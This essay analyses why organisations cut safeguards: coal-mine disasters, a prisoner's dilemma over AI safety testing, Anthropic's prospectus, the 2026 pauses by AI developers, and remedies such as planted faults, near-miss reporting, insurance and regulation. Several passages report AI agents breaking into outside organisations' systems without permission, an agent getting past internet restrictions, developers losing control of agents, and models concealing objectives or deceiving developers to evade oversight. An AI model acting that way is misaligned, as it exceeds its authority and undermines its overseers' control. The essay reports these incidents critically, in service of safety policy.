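The coal mines relaxed much sooner. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found no lasting reduction in accidents beyond the second year after a disaster, but weak evidence that productivity stayed lower. The mines may therefore have kept some of their new precautions after the benefit had gone. Five disasters are too few to date the change precisely, and the gap with mines in other states may have closed partly because those mines improved. Still, if the gains faded within a few years, the mines were probably responding more to public attention or fear of blame than to a revised estimate of the risk. That attention was also local, with internet searches for mining accidents rising most in the states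 where the disasters happened. The effect on other mines was weaker when the study included those up to 400 kilometres away.

Safety laws stay in force after attention to a disaster fades. The American mine safety acts of 1952, 1969 and 1977 each followed a disaster, and the government must still inspect underground mines at least four times a year. However, a law can stay in force without doing much good. Congress passed another mine safety act in 2006, a year with two of the five disasters, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues report that it had no measurable effect on severe accidents.

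## Competition between AI developers and the cost of delay

After a mining disaster, hourly output at coal mines in the same state fell by about a tenth, apparently because the mines had become more careful. An AI developer that holds back a new model for more testing also gives up output, and it may lose customers to a rival that does not wait, so competition increases the potential loss from any safeguard that takes time.

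### Two developers and one choice

Suppose two developers each have a new model that they can release now or test for six more weeks. Testing costs $1 million and lowers the probability of a severe failure from 2% to 0.5%. A failure would cost the developer $200 million, as in the running example, so testing reduces its expected loss from failure by $3 million. But if only one developer tests, it loses $4 million of business to the other.

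The table compares each outcome with both developers releasing now, and gives the first developer's result first.

| Gain or loss in $ millions | Second developer tests | Second developer releases now |
|---|---|---|
| First developer tests | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| First developer releases now | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the second developer tests, the first gains $4 million by releasing and $2 million by testing. If the second releases, the first breaks even by releasing and loses $2 million by testing. Each developer is therefore better off releasing, whatever the other does. So both release, although each would have been $2 million better off if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

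Two competing AI developers may skip safety testing even if both judge the risk correctly. Promising each other to test does not help, because a developer that fully trusts its rival to test still gains by releasing its own system untested.

If only one developer tests, testing costs it $5 million instead of $1 million. To break even, testing would then have to lower the probability of failure by 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.5, but it lowers it by only 1.5. The extra $4 million is not a cost to society, because the rival gains it.

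### When competition is not the problem

Let *S* be the expected loss that testing saves the developer, *D* the direct cost of testing, and *M* the business that moves to a rival that does not test. Testing is the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

*S* − *D* > *M*.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if *S* − *D* is positive but smaller than *M*.

| Case ($ millions) | *S* | *D* | *M* | Result |
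|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3 | 1 | 4 | Both release, and both would rather have tested |
| Customers rarely switch | 3 | 1 | 1 | Both test |
| The developer bears a quarter of the loss | 0.75 | 1 | 4 | Both release, and neither regrets it |

In the last case, a developer could blame competition for a decision it would have made anyway. An agreement between the two developers would not help, because testing costs each of them a net $0.25 million even when both do it. Testing by both would still be worth $4 million to society. The obstacle is the external cost, which would remain even without a rival.

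Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also reward care, an effect he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

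Suppose a developer loses $3 million through lost recruits and damaged trust if it releases early while its rival tests. Its gain from releasing alone then falls from $4 million to $1 million, so it would rather test if its rival tests, but it would still rather release if its rival releases. In this version, called an assurance game, the developer's choice depends heavily on whether it trusts its rival to test. It should test if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will.

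The evidence for this effect is Amodei's own account of his company's recruiting, and he concedes that competition also drives a race to the bottom. The AI commentator thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws other companies towards better practices but also into a faster race for capability. If even the best practices are inadequate, as thezvi believes, the improvement in practices doesn't make up for the faster race.

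Developers also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each of the two developers keeps testing until the other releases early, and then never tests again. In the original game, a developer that releases early gains $2 million once but loses $2 million in every later round. Testing is then worthwhile if, after each round, the chance of another is at least 50%.

That arrangement works only if each developer can see whether its rival tested, and it fails if one early release could put a developer permanently ahead. Some developers think this could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. thezvi concludes from the share prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

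### Anthropic's prospectus

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. A company must file a prospectus with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public, and a false statement in one can lead to lawsuits. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports the warning. It also reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, which helps to explain the warning.

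Anthropic replaces its models every few months, and existing customers move to the new ones. New models would therefore earn a high share of its revenue even if no customer had ever considered leaving. That high share does not show that a developer would lose most of its revenue if it missed one release.

Changes in growth are better evidence of how many customers would leave. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45% in the third. According to thezvi, growth slowed partly because Anthropic's models had compared badly with its rivals' for a while, although usage may also fall in the summer. Customers have plenty of alternatives. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best commercial ones.

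A rough calculation shows what a delay might cost. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so six weeks of revenue from its newer models comes to about $6.2 billion. If a six-week delay lost a tenth of that, it would cost about $620 million. Amodei worries that a swarm of AI agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Against a loss of $200 billion, the delay would break even for society if it lowered the probability by 0.3 percentage points. If Anthropic would have to pay only a tenth of the loss, the delay would have to lower the probability by 3.1 points to be worthwhile for its shareholders. (The lost tenth is a guess, and some of the lost revenue would go to rivals, which makes the delay cheaper for society than this.)

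Lost revenue would also hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt a company that could cut its costs. Anthropic has promised Google at least $114.5 billion for computing power, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). With some exceptions, it owes this money whether or not it uses the computing power.

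Press reports on the prospectus give figures for some of these subjects and not for others.

| Subject | Figure reported |
|---|---|
| Revenue from models less than six months old | More than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue |
| Revenue from customers later found to be breaking Anthropic's rules or terms | 5% to 7% of revenue over nine months |
| Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $269 billion in total |
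| Recent delay to the training of a new model | More than a month |
| Progress lost to rivals because of safety measures | None |
| Probability or cost of a catastrophe | None |
| Amount of a catastrophic loss that insurers could cover | None |

The second row comes closest to showing what a safeguard costs. Anthropic's revenue over those nine months was about $33 billion, so those customers paid it $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Detecting and blocking them sooner would have cost Anthropic some of that money.

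Anthropic's S-1 filing describes the largest risks but does not quantify them. It warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei has elsewhere put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but Nolan does not attribute that estimate to the filing. Anthropic also warns that it may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because they have become better at concealing their objectives.

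CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's doubt that any single insurer, or perhaps the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Without insurance, the company pays no yearly premium for the risk, and other people bear any losses it cannot pay for.

Anthropic has a good reason to leave figures on the risk of catastrophe out of its filing, since a stated probability that later looked too low might bring a lawsuit. But investors who read the filing can roughly estimate what a delay would cost, and they have no figure for the harm it might prevent.

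### A dropped pledge, incidents and pauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. As of 2025, the policy required the company to weaken a model or postpone its release if the necessary safeguards were not ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

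This fits the game well. A developer that is far ahead can wait without losing many customers, so *M* is small. When a rival is close behind, *M* is large, and the new policy no longer requires a pause.

Yet during the same months, Anthropic was withholding a model called Mythos, which it considered too dangerous for the public. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by Tech Trenches, quotes a later post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company can therefore loosen its formal commitments and still accept a long delay, although a voluntary delay is easier to abandon.

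In July, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had entered outside organisations' systems without permission during tests. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. By its own account in *Path to Astra*, it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training, The Indian Express reports.

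On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

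Later that month, OpenAI announced a wider pause that covered the training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past restrictions on internet access. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

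In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and said it was investing "significantly more" in the ability to intervene quickly when its models misbehave. The quoted words do not specify how much computing power this involves or whether safety's share of the total has grown. That share would shrink if a company doubled its computing power for safety but tripled it for everything else.

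### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

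Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. They are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed.

The true delay is probably shorter. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is transferring more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The second group alone is about 2% of the company's 5,300 employees.

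Mynavi News also reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During the wait, the company will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave similarly, accepting a short wait on its own and asking for a longer one that also binds its rivals.

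Tech Trenches suggests a less generous explanation. A company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford a compulsory wait, government tests and outside evaluators, while a smaller competitor would have to pay for the same measures with much less money. Both explanations could be true, because a rule can solve a real dilemma and still favour the companies that proposed it.

Investors, at least, did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the essay. If investors do reward a delay, *M* is smaller than the prospectus implies, and Anthropic may not be in a prisoner's dilemma over six weeks.

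### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about safety. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is close to saying that OpenAI cut its safeguards because of competition. No court has ruled on these claims.

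OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed similar incidents, which gives OpenAI's complaint some basis but may also mean that the whole industry took too little care.

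IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is too little to affect any decision about a release. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and is seeking court orders to restrict what the company does, either of which could cost far more than the penalties.

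### Two explanations for the pauses

The events of 2026 can be read as another case of an industry tightening safeguards only after a visible failure, as the coal mines did. Anthropic weakened its pledge in February, and both companies paused some of their work within weeks of the July disclosures. On this reading, developers will relax their safeguards again once the incidents fade from memory.

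The companies say they are responding instead to what their models can do, and earlier decisions support them. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release for further tests, even though competitors were rushing out their own models and he was closing a large funding round, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

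| Decision | What came before it | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | An internal warning about biological weapons | Capability |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June 2026 | A judgement that the model was too dangerous for the public | Capability |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some work, August 2026 | The July disclosures, and concern at OpenAI about how well its next model could hack | Both |
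| OpenAI widens its pause, September 2026 | An agent that got past restrictions on internet access | Visible failure |
| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal concern about unauthorised behaviour, after a summer of incidents | Both |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Faster progress and the July incidents, but no new incident of its own | Both |

The first two rows show that developers sometimes tighten safeguards before a visible failure, though failures may still lead to more tightening than warnings do. The first delay lasted about a week. The second lasted four months, but Anthropic was withholding a finished model from the public and could still use it and train the next one. Stopping training slows the developer's own progress, and the clearest examples of developers doing that came after July.

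The August pauses are weaker evidence than they seem that developers respond to failures, because capability was rising at the same time. If developers who respond to failures were certain to pause that month, and developers who respond to capability had an even chance of pausing, the pauses would favour failures as the explanation by only two to one.

Legal pressure explains less of the sequence so far. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic a formal demand for information in October, and California subpoenaed OpenAI the same month, both after the pauses of August and September. Axios reported that the Commission's inquiry had begun some weeks before it became public, so the companies may have felt some pressure earlier. California's lawsuit cannot have caused Anthropic's training delay, because Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus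 on 26 October, three weeks before the state sued its rival. Companies could still have paused because they expected legal trouble, and the prospectus made Anthropic legally answerable for what it told investors.

Some critics see this as marketing. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that readings of Amodei's September essay ranged from a ploy to promote the share sale to a proposal that fell far short of what was needed. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic presented the same delay as a risk before the sale and as leadership afterwards, and that it released new models ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches also argues that outsiders cannot verify the delay, since they never saw the original date and will not see training begin. It accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because lying in a prospectus is dangerous.

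A delay can be real and also bring good publicity. But if the publicity partly offsets the cost of delaying, Anthropic might stop delaying once the public loses interest.

### Evidence that could separate them

Failures and capability are hard to separate because they rise together. An agent that can break into another company's systems is both more capable and more likely to cause an incident. The most useful evidence would come from periods when one changed without the other.

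If no serious incident occurs in 2027 while models keep improving, developers who take precautions in response to failures would probably relax them, while those responding to capability would not. In the coal mines, the fall in accidents did not clearly last beyond the second year. If developers' precautions also lapse within a couple of years, even though their models have become far more capable, capability is unlikely to have been the reason for those precautions.

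Incidents that stayed private for a while would also help show whether developers respond to failures or to publicity. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May 2026, and Google disclosed this in September after a newspaper asked about it. Records of what Google changed in each of those months would show which it was responding to. The same test applies to the 80 or more times that OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents. If OpenAI paused work after many of the incidents that nobody outside the company knew about, its account of itself becomes much more credible, whereas pausing only after incidents that became public would do the same for Bonta's description of its culture.

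Internal documents could also show when the companies made these decisions. A June memo proposing to delay a training run would support the companies' explanation, while a proposal first drafted the week after the Hugging Face disclosure would be evidence against it. Companies have little reason to publish such documents, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand them over, as one did with DuPont.

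## Ways to make the cost of failure count in the decision

Lawsuits can expose a company's internal documents, but usually years after it has cut a safeguard. Other remedies act before the manager decides, and each corrects only one fault in the decision. For example, a firm that measures its review team's catch rate may know the team is good and still gain by cutting it if customers bear most of the loss.

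| What goes wrong | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows how many serious faults the safeguard catches | Planted faults, near-miss reports |
| The manager's budget includes the salaries but not the risk | A yearly risk charge |
| Outsiders bear much of the loss | Liability, insurance |
| The pressure to cut grows in booms, in recessions and as memories fade | Removal conditions fixed in advance, countercyclical rules, independent risk officers |
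| The organisation would gain from the cut and knows it | Legal duties, outside assessors |

### Planting known faults

The review team in the running example is worth its $2 million only if it catches more than half of serious faults. Real ones are too rare to measure this, but the firm can plant faults of its own and count how many the team catches. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to work on radar monitors and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

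Airports use it most. Their software, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test.

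How many planted faults would the firm need? Suppose it wants to tell a team that catches 70% from one that catches 50%, with no more than a 5% chance of error in either direction. For two catch rates *c*₀ and *c*₁, the approximate number is

*n* = [1.645 × (√(*c*₀(1 − *c*₀)) + √(*c*₁(1 − *c*₁))) / (*c*₁ − *c*₀)]².

This gives about 62. Because reviewers catch whole faults, the firm needs a few more in practice.

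| Planted faults | Catches needed to pass | Chance that a 50% team passes | Chance that a 70% team fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 35% |
| 30 | 19 | 10% | 16% |
| 67 | 41 | 4% | 5% |

Planting 67 faults is a small test for a firm that makes a million decisions a year, and the result would be far more informative than ten years without a disaster. A finer distinction, such as telling 70% from 65%, would take nearly 950 planted faults.

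Judging individual reviewers also takes more tests per person than deciding whether to fund the whole team, because a firm can pool everyone's results for the funding decision. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needed about 100 tests per screener to rank its screeners roughly. It needed between 159 and 324 to reach the reliability that experts recommend when a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining.

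There is a case for planting many more than 67 faults. The airport added a fictional item to 2.9% of images, which made targets common enough to keep screeners looking. At the same rate, the firm would plant 29,000 faults a year. If reading each decision costs $2 in wages, the planted faults would add $58,000 to the cost of a $2 million team. The firm would also need a reliable way to cancel any planted payment that the reviewers let through.

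A planted fault may be easier to spot than a real one. In the covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items, while their score on planted images was higher and rose to about 90% during the study. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. A firm that catches 55% of its planted faults should therefore suspect that it catches fewer than half of the real ones.

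A more serious limitation is that people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. CrowdStrike's engineers could have planted hundreds of faulty patterns without including one that exposed the missing 21st value. A high score shows that reviewers are attentive and can find familiar faults, but it may be little evidence that they would find unfamiliar ones.

### Reports of near misses

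In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

The American government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on warnings of this kind. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, agrees not to use the reports against them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also waives penalties for many unintentional violations that people report within ten days. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

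Pooling reports helps because a single firm has too few near misses to learn much from. Suppose ten near misses occur for every severe failure. Over ten years, a firm with a 2% yearly risk of severe failure would expect two near misses, and a firm with a 0.5% risk would expect 0.5. A hundred similar firms that shared their reports would expect 20 a year at the higher risk and five at the lower. If they treated 12 or more in a year as a sign of the higher risk, they would be right at least 97% of the time, whichever risk they faced.

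That calculation fails if people do not report. If staff reported only a quarter of near misses, the high-risk industry would also produce about five reports a year. A rising count may also mean that staff have started to trust the reporting system. For this reason, NASA warns that its reports cannot show how common a hazard is. They are more useful for finding out what can go wrong, and a firm could use them to choose realistic faults to plant. It is also hard to say how many accidents NASA's system has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades.

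Illinois will require similar reports from large AI developers from 2028. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), they must report certain dangerous events within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. One such event is a model deceiving its developer to evade oversight, outside a controlled test and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports go to the state's attorney general, who can also sue the developer, so developers have a reason to read the definition of a reportable event narrowly. Sending reports to NASA was meant to avoid this problem.

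### Charging the manager for the risk

A firm that has measured its catch rate can use it to add a risk charge to the manager's budget. The firm bills the business unit each year for the expected loss it creates, which has the same effect as deducting that loss from profit. Removing review saves $2 million a year but raises the charge by $3 million. A manager paid 5% of any saving would have earned $500,000 over five years by cutting the review team, but with the charge would lose $250,000 under the same bonus formula.

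Srivastava and Sah provide a theoretical basis for such a charge. They write the total cost per decision at automation level *A* as

*TC*(*A*) = *C*ₐᵤₜₒ(*A*) + *C*ₒᵥₑᵣₛᵢgₕₜ(*A*) + *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × *E*[*S* | *H*],

where the first two terms are the costs of automation and of human oversight, and the rest is the expected loss. If each of these costs changes smoothly, the cheapest level is the one at which the saving from slightly more automation equals the increase in expected loss. An ordinary budget contains only the first two terms, so a manager who minimises it will automate too much. The charge adds the missing term. Like the rest of their framework, this part is untested.

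The weakness of this charge is that it depends on an estimate of how often serious faults arise. If they arise in 2% of years, cutting the team raises the charge by 2% × 75% × $200 million, or $3 million. If the manager persuades the firm that the rate is 1.3%, the increase falls to $1.95 million and the cut becomes profitable again. The manager's bonus depends on which estimate the firm uses, and the firm is unlikely to have records that could settle the question.

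The firm can narrow the dispute by having someone with no stake in the result set the fault rate for several years at a time, and by measuring the catch rate with planted faults. Each extra percentage point of catch rate would then reduce the charge by $40,000 a year. This would give the manager a reason to improve the reviewers, which almost nothing in an ordinary budget does.

### What happened when banks priced rare losses

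Banks have tried on a much larger scale to put a price on rare losses. International rules require them to hold capital (owners' money that can absorb losses) against operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. This includes faults like Knight Capital's.

In 2004 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets these rules, let banks calculate the amount with their own models if supervisors approved the models. The models had to estimate a level that a year's losses would exceed only once in 1,000 years.

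The heavy-tailed losses discussed earlier show why this was so difficult. Suppose a firm has logged 50 incidents in ten years, each costing at least $10,000. On the Pareto distribution, the size that any incident would exceed in only one year out of 1,000 is

$10,000 × 5,000^(1/α),

where 5,000 is the five incidents a year divided by 0.001. If the exponent α is 1.1, the answer is about $23 million. But a log of 50 incidents could easily yield an estimate of 0.8, which gives $420 million, or 1.4, which gives $4.4 million. The two answers differ by a factor of almost 100, and the bank, which finds capital expensive, has every reason to prefer the lower one.

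In 2017 the Committee decided to abolish the internal models because it had concluded that they were too complex and that banks' modelling practices varied too widely for the results to be comparable. It replaced them with a single formula based mainly on the size of a bank's business. A multiplier adjusts the result using a figure equal to 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the previous ten years. A $200 million loss raises that average by $20 million and the figure used in the multiplier by $300 million. National authorities may instead fix the multiplier at one, as the EU and the UK have done, so that past losses do not affect the result.

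A bank can do little to manipulate this formula, but safeguards have almost no effect on the result. A bank that cut a good review team would not have to hold more capital until it suffered losses, and under a fixed multiplier it might not have to even then.

This experience suggests that the exact cost of a rare disaster is hard to calculate. But an internal risk charge only needs to be accurate enough to show whether a safeguard is worth more than it costs. A firm choosing between two review teams that cost the same doesn't need to know how often faults occur, because the team that catches a larger share of them is better at any fault rate.

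### Liability and insurance

If a firm charges its managers only for its own losses, they will still ignore everyone else's. In the case where customers bear half of the $200 million loss, the review team saves the firm an expected $1.5 million a year and costs $2 million. If liability law means customers can expect to recover a fraction *r* of their loss from the firm, the expected saving rises to $1.5 million × (1 + *r*). This exceeds $2 million once *r* is above one third, so the law can change this decision without compensating customers in full.

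Liability often falls short of even that. Victims may not know that an automated system harmed them, and 300,000 people who each lose $100 have little reason to sue separately. DuPont's case shows how far delay can reduce the cost of a judgment to the company, and a firm without enough assets cannot pay one. A revised EU law on defective products makes some claims easier and treats software as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury, property damage and loss of data. People who lose only money, like most victims of a wrongly refused loan, need another legal route.

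Companies could at least be required to describe the losses that fall on others. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Chakravorti argues that the company's prospectus covers harms that might hurt Anthropic but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a public risk statement, that would identify the people responsible for checking the AI and explain whether they can really reject its decisions. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti runs a register of AI harms that would feed such statements, so he has some stake in the proposal. A statement would not by itself shift any losses to the company, but customers and courts could hold the company to what it said.

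Insurance can turn a rare loss into a yearly bill. If an insurer covered the whole $200 million and added 30% to the expected loss for its own costs and profit, it would charge $1.3 million a year with the review team and $5.2 million without it. The manager would see the $3.9 million difference on an invoice, and the insurer would have a reason not to set the price too low, because it would lose money.

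Insurance works only if the insurer checks the safeguard and sets the premium accordingly. If a firm pays the same premium with or without reviewers, it has no financial reason to employ them, and insurance makes it less careful. Insurers also rely on their customers' losses being largely independent. A model that thousands of companies use could fail for all of them on the same day, much as CrowdStrike's update did.

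Some insurers have responded by withdrawing cover. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drew up an exclusion for almost any claim connected with AI, to be used in several kinds of business liability policy. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. Other companies now insure against AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. It assesses each tool before covering it.

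An insurance exclusion can improve the firm's decision. If an old policy would have paid for an AI failure at no extra premium, the firm had little to gain from a good review team. Once the insurer excludes that failure, the firm faces the whole loss and should keep the team, if it has the assets to pay. If it doesn't, the exclusion leaves the victims with nobody to collect from.

### Rules made before the pressure arrives

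A firm may cut even a well-priced safeguard when cash is short or business is booming. To prepare for this, it can write down what evidence would justify removing a review team at the time it sets the team up. In the running example, the firm might remove the team if reviewers catch fewer than 41 of 67 planted faults and fail again after retraining, or if the maximum possible loss falls below $133 million. (At that loss, a team that catches 75% of serious faults saves just enough to cover its salaries.) Five years without a disaster would not justify removing the team.

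However, the people who wrote the conditions can usually rewrite them. Anthropic dropped one such condition, its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, as competition intensified. A commitment is harder to abandon if changing it requires the consent of someone who does not answer to the manager under pressure.

One example from bank regulation is the countercyclical capital buffer, which the Basel Committee introduced in 2010. Regulators make banks hold more capital when lending has grown unusually fast, and let them use it when conditions worsen. As a guide, the extra requirement starts when the ratio of credit to GDP is two percentage points above its long-run trend, and rises to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at ten points. Banks get up to a year's notice of an increase, but reductions take effect immediately.

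Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) studied an earlier Spanish rule that made banks build up reserves in good years, and found that banks with larger reserves supported lending to firms better in the crisis that followed. Regulators still have to be willing to raise the buffer during a boom. The Bank of England had set its buffer at 1% before the pandemic and cut it to zero in March 2020. American regulators had never raised theirs, so they had nothing to release.

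A firm cannot store up a review team in the same way, because reviewers employed during the boom cannot catch faults in the recession if the firm has dismissed them. The closest equivalent would be a cash reserve that the firm builds in good years and may spend only on safeguards, together with a rule that review time grows in line with the number of decisions. In the five-year expansion described earlier, that rule would have prevented the hiring freeze that cut the catch rate to 25%.

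Somebody has to defend such rules when they become inconvenient. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined whether independent risk officers do this at banks. They built an index for more than 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its best-paid staff and earned more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if its risk committee had experienced directors and met often.

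Banks that scored higher on Ellul and Yerramilli's index before the 2008 crisis had lower tail risk during it, fewer bad loans and better returns. Over the whole study period, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next. Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, and would have taken less risk anyway. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for this statistically, but risk officers were not assigned to banks at random. The index also measures the officer's pay and rank, so it is stronger evidence for giving the officer standing than for creating the post. Silicon Valley Bank, where the risk department changed its model when a test gave an unwelcome result, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022.

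### Legal duties and who can enforce them

A firm that gains from cutting these arrangements, and is free to do so, will cut them. Governments have begun to require oversight and audits, but their powers to enforce these requirements differ widely.

| Measure | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, oversight duty from December 2027 | High-risk systems that people can understand, override and stop, and trained overseers with authority | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies |
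| Illinois audit law, from January 2028 | A yearly independent audit of large AI developers | The state's attorney general alone, with penalties of up to $3 million |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator and a board committee | Nobody |

The EU's duty comes closest to protecting a review team. It covers listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but not ordinary payments or share trading, so it would not have applied to Knight Capital. The EU planned to apply it from August 2026 but postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028.

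A company might formally meet the duty and gain little from it. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had too much work and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS also cites a field experiment with 1,400 professionals, in which people checking hiring and credit recommendations were no more likely to follow a fair system than a biased one. The EDPS concludes that overseers need a way to intervene, enough information, the freedom to disagree and a real intention to prevent harm. A regulator can check the first two fairly easily from the system's design, but the others depend on how managers treat a reviewer who delays a decision.

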